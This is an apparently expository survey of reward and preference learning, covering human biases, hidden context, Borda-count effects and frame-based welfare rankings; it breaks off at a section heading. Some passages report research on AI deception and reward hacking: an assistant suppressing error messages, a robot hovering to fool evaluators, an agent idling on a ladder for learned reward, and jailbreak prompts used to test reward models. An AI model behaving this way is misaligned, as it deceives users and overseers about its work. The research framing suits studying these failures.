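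A richer model cannot solve the problem from choices alone, because for any choice percentages and any set of rewards, some values of η make the two agree. Some distortions also leave no circular part in the log odds to detect. If people have a fixed liking for a familiar format, each pair's log odds shift by the difference between the two options' format bonuses. These shifts cancel around every loop, so the learner fits the choices perfectly while counting the bonus as part of the reward. More data of the same kind helps slowly, even when the learner knows how much attention (β) people paid. For weak signals, the number of comparisons needed to tell which of two options is better grows with 1/β², so a tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times as many comparisons.

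Xing looked for circular patterns in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The circular part made up 4.2% of the total squared log odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulated votes that followed Bradley-Terry exactly (p = 0.008). So the votes depart from Bradley-Terry, but only slightly. In the example with three replies, the circular part is 31%. Attention may also not be the cause, because pooling votes from different people and prompts can create cycles too.

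### Plans built on a simplified picture

Planning is more demanding than a single comparison, and people cope by leaving things out. *Value-guided construal* is a theory of what they leave out of a *construal*, the simplified picture of a situation that someone uses to plan. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies the theory to driving, with the example of a driver who is about to overtake. A construal containing only the car ahead is simpler, but planning with it could lead to a crash with a car in the passing lane, so the driver is better off including that car too.

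Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, define the value of a construal c as

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|.

To calculate the value of a construal, which is a simplified picture of the situation, we find the plan π_c that would be best if the construal were true. We then work out how well that plan does in the real situation, U(π_c), and subtract a penalty for each of the |c| elements in the construal. According to the theory, people use the construal with the highest value.

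In the first experiment, 161 people each steered a dot through twelve mazes with seven obstacles and then reported how aware they had been of each obstacle. The theory predicted which obstacles they noticed. It also predicted what people remembered when an obstacle was far from the best path but mattered for choosing it, so they weren't just remembering what they had passed. Ho and colleagues leave open how people find a good construal without first solving the full problem. For preference inference, that question matters less than the finding that people plan without some of the facts in front of them.

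*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) shows how inverse reinforcement learning can infer the wrong preference when a person plans with a simpler map than the learner assumes. In its example, Alice wants coffee and much prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant. She can reach the bakery only by cutting through an unlocked building, but she treats all buildings as obstacles, so she goes to the restaurant. A learner that assumes she considered the route through the building infers that she prefers fast food.

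The same learner can also make the opposite error. If someone stands in a bike lane without realizing it is one, the learner may infer that they want a bicycle to hit them. In general, the learner infers that people don't want the good things they overlooked when planning, and that they accept or even want the harms they didn't foresee.

Rane and colleagues tested this with simulated walkers in three mazes. A walker who didn't notice the openings could reach their favourite goal in only one of the three. The standard learner confidently inferred that they preferred the other goal. A learner that also modelled whether the walker had noticed the openings inferred the preference correctly. The researchers then showed the same paths to 100 people, and 70% judged this walker's preference correctly, compared with at least 98% in three easier cases.

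The instructions told participants that walkers might not be paying attention to the openings, and the researchers built that one possibility into the better learner. But an assistant watching someone in a real city would have to consider a vast number of things the person might have overlooked.

### False beliefs about how the world works

Unlike Alice, who left something out of her plan, some people consider everything relevant but are wrong about some of it. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, describe a person who follows the maximum causal entropy model but computes the values using their own beliefs about what each action does. The standard learner computes them using the real transition function, so it can mistake a false belief for an unusual preference, as with the walk to the closed café.

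Suppose a walker can cross a frozen pond in 5 minutes or go round it in 10, and each minute lowers her utility by 1. The ice is safe, but she believes there is a 10% chance of falling through, which would lower her utility by 100. She therefore expects to lose 5 + 10 = 15 by crossing and 10 by going round. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she goes round 99% of the time.

A learner that assumes she knows the ice is safe must attribute that gap of 5 to her preferences. If it is given the value she places on a minute of walking and its reward function has a term for ice, it wrongly infers that she dislikes crossing ice by 10, exactly the expected loss from the accident she mistakenly fears. If its reward function counts only minutes, it infers that each minute of walking is worth +1 to her, when the true value is −1.

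Reddy and colleagues found that, in a simulated grid world, standard causal entropy IRL could not recover the rewards of a person with false beliefs. It did recover them once the researchers gave it an estimate of those beliefs, learned from tasks with known goals.

The researchers also asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. Their play best fit the belief that the game runs more slowly than it does. The researchers then built an assistant that replaced each key press with the action whose real effect came closest to what the player apparently expected. Players landed more often, and their average agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. This suggests that the estimated beliefs were useful, but the assistance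 also slowed the craft by about 30%, which may make landing easier whatever the player believes.

In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang ran a randomized trial that tested more directly whether people's beliefs affect the feedback they give. The 211 participants helped plan routes for an elf who had to fetch a cookie without falling down a hole. Everyone had the same goal, but half were told that the ground was stable and half that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. The participants then compared routes, corrected them by dragging points, or placed obstacles to interrupt them. They never saw the elf move, so experience could not change their beliefs.

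People who had read the warning rated routes along the edge as riskier, and their feedback shifted towards routes that suit slippery ground. The part of this shift mediated by the risk ratings averaged 0.46 standard deviations (95% interval 0.28 to 0.65). Shaheen and colleagues found no significant difference among the three kinds of feedback, so switching from comparisons to corrections would probably not solve the problem.

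The instructions were blunt, so subtler misconceptions might matter less. The instructions also influenced feedback in ways that the risk ratings did not capture. The trial showed that people's feedback follows their beliefs, but it did not fit a reward function. The evidence that learners infer the wrong rewards when they ignore those beliefs comes from simulations.

### Judging a step by where it leads

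Even someone with true beliefs can mislead a learner by thinking ahead. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, opens with the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, a helpful assistant would look for a healthier ice cream.

The standard models in IRL allow for such foresight because Q* includes future rewards, but learning from comparisons usually does not. The learner adds up the rewards within each of two clips of behaviour and applies the Bradley-Terry rule to the totals. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), give the example of a robot on a grid with treasure in one corner. In one clip the robot moves towards the treasure and in the other it moves away, but it doesn't reach the treasure in either. Both totals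 are zero, so the learner's model predicts that people will be indifferent, when they would surely pick the robot heading for the treasure.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, proposed a more realistic rule. The person scores a clip as

r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(s_{T−1}) + V(s_T),

where V(s_T) is the value of being in the state where the clip ends, counting everything the person expects to follow. A learner that leaves out V can explain the choices only by giving rewards to states that lead somewhere good. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the clips are single steps from a shared starting point and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward is V itself, plus a constant. With longer clips, the learner ends up with a mixture of reward and value.

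This can be disastrous, even though it rewards the assistant for making progress, as Marklund and colleagues show with a three-state model. We can picture the states as days spent looking after a fruit tree. On each ordinary day there is a 1% chance that the fruit ripens. Picking it then takes a day on a ladder, which the owner values at -1, and the next day the owner enjoys fruit worth 20. Then the wait begins again. A robot that picks the fruit whenever it is ripe earns the owner an average of 0.19 a day.

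| State | True reward | Reward learned from single-step comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 |
| On the ladder | −1 | 18.6 |
| Eating the fruit | 20 | 19.8 |

The robot does best under the learned rewards by climbing the ladder and staying there, which earns it 18.6 a day while the owner loses 1 a day. No other behaviour would be worse for the owner. A much smaller error has the same result. If the learner's only error is giving the ladder +1 instead of −1, staying on the ladder earns the robot 1 a day and picking the fruit earns it only 0.21.

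This is possible because the robot can't visit the high-reward state often but can stay in the state before it as long as it likes. Something similar has happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward function went to the top of the ladder and stayed there. The theorem about severe failure covers only the three-state model, and Marklund and colleagues leave to future work how often ordinary environments have these two features.

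*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* shows that a learner that includes V in its model can, in principle, infer the person's goals whatever the person believes about the future, as long as the person's choices follow the rule that includes V.

### What happens when the learner knows the bias

One might conclude that the ideal person to learn from would be perfectly rational. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that this is often false. They started from the equation that a perfectly rational planner solves,

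V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)],

and created biased people by changing one part of it at a time. Replacing the maximum with a softer version produces random errors. Distorting P produces optimism, pessimism or an illusion of control, and transforming r can make losses count for more than gains. Replacing the sum of present and future reward with whichever is larger gives someone who cares about the best moment of an experience. Lowering γ, or cutting off the calculation after a few steps, makes a person short-sighted.

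The researchers ran exact Bayesian inference on simulated behaviour in twenty small random environments, with 64 possible reward functions in each. When the learner knew the person's bias, it did better than with a perfectly rational person for at least one strength of every type of bias except the distorted view of gains and losses.

A driving simulation shows why a short-sighted driver can reveal more about its preferences than a far-sighted one. The researchers gave the driver one of four reward functions and had it plan 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead. When it planned 7 steps ahead, it merged between two other cars in much the same way under all four, so its behaviour revealed almost nothing (0.004 nats of information, where 1.39 would identify the reward function completely). When it planned only 3 steps ahead, it left the road to overtake if its reward function gave speed enough weight and merged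 otherwise, which revealed 0.70 nats. Random errors can be informative for a related reason. Someone who always picks the better option reveals only which one it is. A Boltzmann-rational person picks it more often the larger its advantage, so the frequency of their choices also reveals how much better it is.

When the learner instead assumed that a biased person was Boltzmann-rational, inference became much worse, sometimes worse than if the learner had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. This loss was far larger than the differences between biases under the right model. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a small nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. The Boltzmann learner infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one, which is another form of the error with the delayed good.

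The learner could avoid most of this error with an imperfect model. In many cases, assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength worked better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. So did mistaking one kind of short-sightedness for another, such as assuming a low discount factor γ when the person stopped planning after a few steps. This suggests that identifying a person's main bias matters more than measuring it precisely. But each simulated person had a single bias, which the researchers had chosen. Real people have several at once, and the learner has to work out which ones, often from the same behaviour it uses to infer their preferences.

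The table lists the departures together with the error that each tends to cause in a learner that ignores it.

| What the person does | What the learner assumes | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Values a gamble in the light of the alternative | Each gamble has a fixed value | Infers differences in value that hold only for the pairs it saw |
| Picks the best option they noticed | They considered every option on the learner's list | Overvalues whatever sets the chosen option apart; can infer the opposite of the truth |
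| Pays more attention to some comparisons than others | Equal attention to all | Undervalues differences that are hard to see; can reverse a ranking |
| Plans with some facts left out | They planned with all the facts | Treats missed opportunities as unwanted and unforeseen harms as acceptable |
| Acts on false beliefs about consequences | They know the real consequences | Turns a mistaken fear into a dislike, or a mistaken hope into a liking |
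| Judges a clip partly by where it leads | They add up the rewards inside the clip | Overvalues steps on the way to a goal |
| Looks only a few steps ahead | They look all the way ahead | Overvalues what is near and undervalues what is far |

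## How does hidden context make a decision rule more complex?

A person with no biases can still mislead a learner by responding to something the learner doesn't see. Suppose someone checks the forecast every morning and takes an umbrella if rain is coming, which happens on 20% of days. On those days the umbrella is worth +10 to them. On other days it is a nuisance worth −1, and leaving it at home is always worth 0. Given the forecast, their decision rule is very simple, because they always choose the better option.

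The learner has no forecast and records only whether the person took the umbrella. The person takes it 20% of the time, so the Bradley-Terry model gives it a reward of log(0.2/0.8), or −1.39, relative to taking nothing. But the umbrella's average value is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−1) = +1.2, so the learner gets the sign wrong. If it had to choose between always and never keeping an umbrella in the person's bag, it would choose never.

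The error arises because each choice shows which option was better that day but not by how much. The person would make the same choices whether the umbrella were worth +2 or +1,000 on rainy days. Random mistakes help the learner a little, since people make fewer of them when more is at stake. If the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, they take the umbrella almost every time rain is coming and 27% of the time otherwise, or 42% overall. The learner then infers that the umbrella is worth −0.34, which is closer to the truth but still negative.

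Some reward always fits the percentages when there are only two options, but with three, leaving out the context can produce choices that no reward in the learner's model fits. Suppose a commuter can cycle, take the bus or take a taxi. On the 60% of mornings that are dry, she ranks them in that order. On wet mornings she prefers the bus, then the taxi, then the bike. A learner that doesn't record the weather sees her choose the bike over the bus 60% of the time, the bike over the taxi 60% of the time, and the bus over the taxi every time. Under Bradley-Terry, the first two percentages imply that the bus and the taxi have equal rewards, but the third requires an infinite gap between them.

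Hidden moods can produce circular preferences like our diner's. Suppose three moods are equally common, and each one's ranking is the previous one's with the top dish moved to the bottom. Then soup beats salad, salad beats pasta and pasta beats soup, each 67% of the time. The diner's figures of 73% are too high for this explanation. Any consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences, so the three percentages can add up to at most 200 across any mixture of moods. The diner's add up to 219, so something else must be involved, such as a mood that depends on which dishes are on offer.

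### Comparison learning as an election

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the general theory. It represents a person's utility as u(a, z), where a is the option and z is the hidden context, which varies between comparisons. The person picks the option with the higher utility given z, and chooses at random if they tie. The learner never sees z, so it observes only p(a, b), the share of comparisons in which a beats b, and has to give each option a single number û(a).

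The variable z can be a fact that the person knows and the learner doesn't, such as the forecast or the day of the week. When a company pools data from many people, z includes who made each judgement. When it pools judgements made for different purposes, with some raters looking for helpful answers and others for harmless ones, z includes the purpose. It can also be a momentary error. If z adds an independent, normally distributed amount to the utility of each option, the result is the Thurstone-Mosteller model, an old model of noisy choice. The theory therefore treats good reasons, disagreements and mistakes alike, which is realistic because the learner's data don't distinguish them.

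As we saw with limited attention, a Bradley-Terry learner that sees every pair equally often ranks options by their total wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this also holds with hidden context. They express the ranking through the *Borda count*, which is the average probability that an option beats another:

BC(a) = (1/|A|) Σ p(a, b),

where |A| is the number of options and the sum runs over all of them. Apart from a change of scale, this is the voting rule of Jean-Charles de Borda, in which each voter ranks the candidates and a candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below it. The result also assumes unlimited data and a learner that can give each option any reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces the underlying identity back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, although Zermelo assumed that the choices really did follow the model.

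The proof relies on the fact that, at the best fit, the learner's model predicts exactly as many wins for each option as that option really had. If it predicted too few, raising that option's reward slightly would make the data more probable. If the learner gives option *a* a higher reward than option *b*, its model predicts that *a* does better than *b* against every other option and wins most comparisons between the two. So *a* has more predicted wins than *b*, and therefore more actual wins.

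The commuter example shows how this ranking can go wrong. The table lists each option's value in each kind of weather and what the learner infers.

| Option | Worth on dry days (60%) | Worth on wet days (40%) | Average worth | Wins in 100 comparisons of each pair | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike | 5 | 0 | 3.0 | 120 | 1.24 |
| Bus | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 140 | 1.55 |
| Taxi | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 40 | 0 |

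The bike is worth the most on average, and it beats each of the others in most comparisons. The learner still ranks the bus first, because the bus wins every comparison with the taxi. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking can disagree with average utility even when the majority agrees with average utility on every pair.

Hidden context cannot reverse the ranking of two options if one is better than the other in every context. The better option beats everything the other beats, so it has the higher Borda count. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses this fact to recover safety preferences that a whole crowd shares. *AllotNet* (2026), which models moral judgements about humanitarian aid, warns that Borda count can rank a dominated option highest, but this cannot happen if "dominated" means worse in every context.

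Equivalently, the Borda count replaces an option's utility in each context with its percentile among all the options, then averages these percentiles across contexts. The bike's utility of 5 on a dry day therefore counts for no more than the bus's utility of 2 on a wet day, because each is the best option that day.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a chatbot that advises students about applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Their feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less, which saves the majority a small inconvenience but deprives poorer students of information they need to afford college. Mentioning the grants would produce higher average utility. But they point out that a rule that gives full weight to strong preferences can favour whoever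 holds the most extreme views.

Voting theory also predicts that people who understand the system may misreport their preferences. Suppose the table describes a hundred raters instead of a hundred mornings, and 60 favour the bike while 40 favour the bus. If the 60 falsely claim to prefer the taxi to the bus, the bus drops from 140 wins to 80 and the bike comes first.

### When comparisons reveal average utility

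Comparison learning gives the same ranking as average utility if the context affects all options in the same way. Let the error ε(a) be the difference between option a's utility in a particular context and its average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the two rankings agree if the errors are independent across options, have the same distribution for each option, and satisfy a mild condition that rules out some odd distributions. The difference between two such errors is equally likely to favour either option, so the option with the higher average utility wins more than half the time. It also does better against every third option than the other does.

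The umbrella example violates this condition. The forecast changes the value of taking the umbrella by 11 but not the value of leaving it at home. Taking it has a mean advantage of +1.2 but a median advantage of −1, and with two options the learner infers the sign of the advantage from the median. The condition is therefore plausible for small lapses of judgement, which might affect any option, but much less plausible for facts that matter a great deal to one option and not at all to another.

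Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the average, even with unlimited comparisons of every pair. If the umbrella were worth +2 on rainy days instead of +10, its average value would be 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 = −0.4, but the choices would be identical. Any algorithm must therefore give the same answer in both cases, and that answer will be wrong in one of them.

Other kinds of data can help. If the person rated the umbrella every day on a meaningful numerical scale, fitting the ratings by least squares would recover the average of 1.2. But people may not use such a scale consistently, which is one reason researchers ask for comparisons instead.

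Repeated comparisons are another option if people choose with some noise, since the frequencies of their choices then indicate how much they care. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) starts from an earlier finding that average utility cannot be recovered from only one comparison per user, and examines how many repetitions per user and task would be enough. The learner would need information about which comparisons share a context, but not what that context is. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, report a related finding by Qin and colleagues that comparisons of two answers cannot reveal what types of annotators a crowd contains, so researchers need rankings of three or more.

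### Learning a range of utilities

If a learner can't recover the average, it might at least notice that context matters. *Distributional preference learning* gives each option a range of possible utilities instead of one number. In the simpler of the two versions that Siththaranjan and colleagues tested, the range is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the model predicts that a beats b with probability

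Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version divides the scale into evenly spaced values and learns a probability for each. In both, the spread represents variation across contexts, so it doesn't disappear as data accumulate.

The first test of the method used artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Each option below 0.8 was worth its own number. Each option above 0.8 was worth either twice its number or nothing, depending on a hidden coin flip, so its average value was still its own number. Ordinary preference learning closely followed the Borda count, which ranks the option worth 1 on average below an option worth 0.5. The distributional version correctly gave the options above 0.8 a wide spread of values.

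One experiment used a public dataset of chatbot answers in which raters had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The learner had no labels showing which standard applied to each pair. The experiment measured hidden context with r², the share of the total variation in utility that comes from differences between the answers themselves. An r² of 1 would mean that context made no difference.

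For the normal version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the two combined. It also fell for the other version, from 0.63 and 0.53 to 0.41. The measure therefore detected a hidden context that the researchers knew was there. The values for a single objective are also well below 1, which could be due to disagreement among raters, random error, or both.

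Mixing the two objectives causes a practical problem. Some *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to make a chatbot misbehave, work by setting helpfulness against harmlessness. The researchers used a set of these prompts, each paired with a safe and a harmful answer, and counted how often each learned reward function scored the harmful answer higher.

| Reward function | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
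|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional (evenly spaced values) | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The risk-averse version scores each answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution instead of its mean. A harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt tends to have a wide spread, because it does well by one standard and badly by the other, so its 1st percentile is low. This reduced the preference for harmful answers from 25.1% to 13.4% and lowered accuracy about helpfulness by two percentage points. Learning distributions without the risk aversion raised the preference for harmful answers to 32.1%. The experiment tested only the reward functions and did not train a chatbot on them.

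Risk aversion works here because the designers already know that the bad end of the range matters most, but it would not help with the umbrella. If the person takes the umbrella 20% of the time, the version that uses normal distributions must infer a lower mean for taking it than for leaving it at home, whatever the spread, because a normal distribution's mean equals its median. Scoring the umbrella by its 1st percentile would then lower its score further. The method can flag that the umbrella's value varies, but someone still has to find out why.

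Researchers have since tried to model the context itself. *AllotNet* lists reward models that mix several sets of preferences or infer an unobserved context for each user. Its own model combines several sets of values, with weights that depend on facts the researchers recorded.

### Context that lasts

When a hidden context lasts through a series of choices, it also links those choices to each other. Suppose a driver passes two forks on the way to work, and the roads from the first fork rejoin before the second. The driver goes left at both forks on half of all trips and right at both on the other half, depending on an errand that the learner doesn't know about.

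In the standard behavioural models, the probability of an action depends only on the current state, which here is the driver's location. The driver turns left half the time at each fork, so the learner's best fit gives each of the four routes a probability of 25%. The fitted model predicts a mixed route, left then right or right then left, on half of all trips, although the driver never takes one. With ten forks, it would predict mixed routes 99.8% of the time. It also implies that the driver is indifferent at every fork, when the driver actually cares about every turn.

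Even the Boltzmann model with unrestricted rewards cannot represent this driver, because no policy that depends only on the current location can reproduce these trips. The best fit has a KL divergence of log 2 per trip, or one bit, which is the amount of information in the hidden errand.

The learner's error is noticeable because the driver's errand stays the same at both forks. If the driver had a new reason to go left or right at each fork, all four routes would be equally common. The learner's model would then fit perfectly, but it would still wrongly infer that the driver is indifferent.

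If the learner added the previous turn to the state, it would predict every trip correctly by assuming that the driver likes to repeat turns. But its predictions could fail if roadworks closed the left branch at the first fork. On a day when the errand was to the left, the driver would have to go right at the first fork and would then turn left at the second, where the learner would predict another right turn.

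Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem in medical records. In their opening example, one treatment is best for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure, and another is best for everybody else. The doctors always choose correctly, but nobody has recorded the patients' blood pressure. Standard IRL might infer that the second treatment is better and that the doctors choose badly a quarter of the time.

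Their method assumes instead that the experts choose nearly optimally and estimates how much missing information would be needed to make this true. It first fits one reward function to all the recorded behaviour and freezes it. It then adjusts the rewards separately for each sequence of decisions and penalises the size of each adjustment, so the adjustments explain only what the shared reward function could not. Each adjustment is fixed for the whole sequence, so a single hidden fact can account for several decisions without adding to the penalty each time.

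One of their simulated tasks has the same structure as our driver's trips. Standard IRL predicted 59.6% of the actions correctly around the two decision points, compared with nearly 100% elsewhere. With the adjustments, accuracy at the decision points rose to 98.4%. This increase alone is weak evidence, because the method fits the adjustment for each path to the actions on that path.

The sizes of the adjustments are better evidence. The average size was 1.1 in this task and 1.2 in a task with a single fork, and each task hides one bit of information. The average was 2.7 when two independent hidden facts controlled the two forks. In a cancer treatment simulator, the size rose from 0.54 to 0.91 and then to 1.65 as the researchers hid more of the patient's condition.

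Benac and colleagues also applied the method to real intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure. When the learner had only the time, the average adjustment was 13.66. Adding measurements that barely predict treatment left it almost unchanged at 13.56, but adding all the recorded measurements reduced it to 5.63. The remaining adjustment might reflect things that doctors saw at the bedside and nobody wrote down. It could also reflect disagreement or error, because the method treats every departure from the shared reward function as a result of missing information. Benac and colleagues present this as an assumption for people who trust the doctors more than the records. The method estimates how much information might be missing but doesn't identify what it was.

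### When the person sees less than the learner

People can also have less information than the AI system they are judging. They often see only part of its work, while its records contain everything. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of an assistant that installs software while the user reads a log. The assistant can suppress error messages, so an empty log might mean that it never attempted the installation or that the installation failed and it hid the error.

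Suppose the user values a failure with a visible error at −5, a failure with a hidden error at −6, and no attempt at 0. When the user sees a silent log, they think there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance of no attempt, so they value what they see at 0.1 × (−6) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.6. A learner that assumes the user saw everything assigns this −0.6 to the hidden failure. It concludes that the user would much rather have a hidden failure than a visible one, although the user actually prefers the visible one.

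Lang and colleagues model the person as Boltzmann-rational about the value they expect given their beliefs about what happened. They prove that if such feedback leads a system away from the best policy, the system must make its work look better than it is, sacrifice real value to correct an unfavourable impression, or do both. For example, to prove that an installation succeeded, it might sacrifice value by filling the log with details the user didn't want.

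If the learner knows what the user believes, it can avoid some of these mistakes but not all. In our example it would know that 0.1 times the value of a hidden failure plus 0.9 times the value of no attempt equals −0.6. The true values of −6 and 0 satisfy this equation, but so do +3 and −1, which would mean the user likes hidden failures. Lang and colleagues call the set of such undetectable differences the *ambiguity*.

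In four small simulated cases, standard learning never found the best policy, while a learner that knew the person's beliefs found it in three. The researchers attribute one of those three successes to luck, because some ambiguity remained. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportional error in the inferred values.

Writing down a person's beliefs about every possible sequence of events seems impractical. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest that people think in terms of a smaller number of features. They cite an experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball but sometimes only hovered in front of it. Evaluators watching on video mistook this for a grasp and approved. A learner with an accurate model of the evaluators' beliefs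 could attribute their approval to grasping instead of hovering.

In this *human belief model*, the true value of an episode is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the person likes it. The person's feedback is the same sum, but uses the features they believe are present. The learner can work out the true values if adding and subtracting the combinations of features that people believe they have seen can produce every combination that really occurs.

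For example, suppose a reviewer cares whether code is correct and whether it is tidy, but assumes that tidy code is always correct and untidy code is always wrong. Her feedback shows only how much she values the two features together, so the learner cannot tell how she would value code that is tidy but wrong. If she notices that even one tidy program is wrong, her feedback on it lets the learner separate the two values.

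Since nobody has an exact list of the features a person uses, Lang and Forré also show when the learner can use a broader belief model instead. A broader model works if it can represent every set of values and feedback that the true model allows, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. They propose building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but have not tested this.

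### Rankings that survive every frame

Economists faced a similar problem when they tried to judge people's welfare from inconsistent choices. *(A, f): Choice with Frames* (Salant and Rubinstein, 2008) describes a choice as depending on both a set of options A and a *frame* f. A frame is an observable condition that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options, such as the order of names on a ballot or the option a website preselects.

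Rain changes what an umbrella is worth, so by this definition the weather is not a frame. The distinction affects what a learner should try to find. A person's preferences differ with the weather, and averaging them over days is meaningful. When the context is a ballot order, however, the person may have only one preference, and averaging over the orders mixes it with the distortion. The hidden variable z covers both cases, and a learner cannot tell from the choices alone which one applies.

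An observer who doesn't see the frames can infer very little from the choices without further assumptions. Salant and Rubinstein prove that any record of which options a person sometimes picks from each set can be produced by some rule with frames. Suppose someone multiplies the value of each product by the number of advertisements they have seen for it, and buys the one with the highest result. With enough advertising they will buy anything, so an observer can't infer what they like from a list of things they sometimes buy.

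In another of their examples, a person ranks x above y and y above z, and picks the best option in a good mood but the worst in a bad one. Offered all three, this person sometimes picks x and sometimes z, but never y. Offered y and one of the others, they sometimes pick y. No transitive ranking explains these choices, even though the person has a clear ranking. Even when a transitive ranking does explain someone's choices, it may mix preference with procedure. For a person with limited attention, the ranking that fits reflects the order in which they notice things as much as the order in which they like them.

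*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009) responds by keeping only the rankings that all the choices support. It ranks x above y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available, under any of the conditions considered. The commuter never takes a taxi when she could take the bus, so the bus ranks above the taxi. Her choice between the bike and the bus varies, as does her choice between the bike and the taxi, so the bike has no rank relative to either. The Bradley-Terry learner produced a complete ranking from the same behaviour, but put the wrong option first.

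If the person chose an option under the conditions considered, this relation, P*, never ranks it below another option that was also available. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other relation with this property makes more distinctions than P*. They also prove that P* never ranks options in a circle, provided the observer knows what the person would choose from every finite set of options.

That proviso matters for anyone who collects only pairwise comparisons. A diner who always chose soup over salad, salad over pasta, and pasta over soup would seem to have circular preferences. But if the diner chooses soup when all three dishes are available, pasta no longer ranks above soup, and the preferences are no longer circular.

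Because P* is this cautious, it often leaves options unranked. A single conflicting choice is enough to leave two options unranked, and considering more conditions can only remove rankings. Applied literally to a Boltzmann-rational person, who picks every option occasionally, P* would rank nothing. P* may also appear to give two options a clear order when the data omit a frame that would have changed the person's choice between them.

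Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to recover some rankings by excluding choices that are poor guides to welfare, such as those made under confusion or manipulation. They also treat states such as hunger as part of what the person is choosing, not as conditions to average over or ignore. The analyst decides which choices to exclude and which states to treat this way. If someone chooses one thing a day in advance and another when the moment comes, some people would trust the earlier choice because it is free of temptation, and others would trust the later one because the person fully appreciates the reward only then. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that an analyst can't settle that dispute from the pattern of choices.

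## How large an error can a small mismatch cause?

Many of the learners described so far left out something big, such as a bias or a weather forecast. Psychologists can improve behavioural models but will probably never make one that is exactly right. Each improvement is worth having if a nearly right model leads to nearly right preferences. But an imperfect model gives no guarantee if even the smallest mismatch can reverse the inferred preferences. Two groups of researchers have used proofs to answer whether a small mismatch can cause a large error, and their answers seem to contradict each other.

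### A tiny quirk that misleads the learner

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies a learner that knows the general form of a person's reward function and estimates its parameters θ by maximum likelihood. The paper measures the mismatch as the KL divergence between the person's choice probabilities and those the learner's model gives for someone with the same preferences, and the error as the squared distance between the estimated and true parameters.

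Their first result concerns people who choose from a continuous range, such as the positions of a dial. For any behavioural model, any finite set of observed choices and any limit on the mismatch, however small, they construct a decision rule that stays within the limit but causes an error comparable to the whole range of possible parameters. Each observed choice is the one the person was most likely to make, so the error doesn't come from unlucky data.

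In an example adapted from theirs, a person sets a heating dial that runs from 0 to 1. They prefer low settings if θ is near 0 and high settings if it is near 1. The person is Boltzmann-rational apart from one quirk. If they prefer low settings, they are also drawn to a band around 0.99 that is only a trillionth of the dial wide, and they stop there a billion times as often as the model predicts. That is still only about once in 1,700 uses, so the KL divergence is about 0.01, half that of predicting a 40% chance of heads for a fair coin. A learner that sees only one setting, in that band, concludes that the person likes high settings when they actually prefer low ones.

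Hong and colleagues doubt that anything like this happens in practice. Their construction starts from the observed choices and changes the decision rule at exactly those points. Settings right next to the band are as unlikely as before, and on a continuous dial the most likely setting can make up only a tiny share of the person's choices. If the same person used the dial thousands of times, the evidence as a whole would point to low settings.

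### When the error stays in proportion

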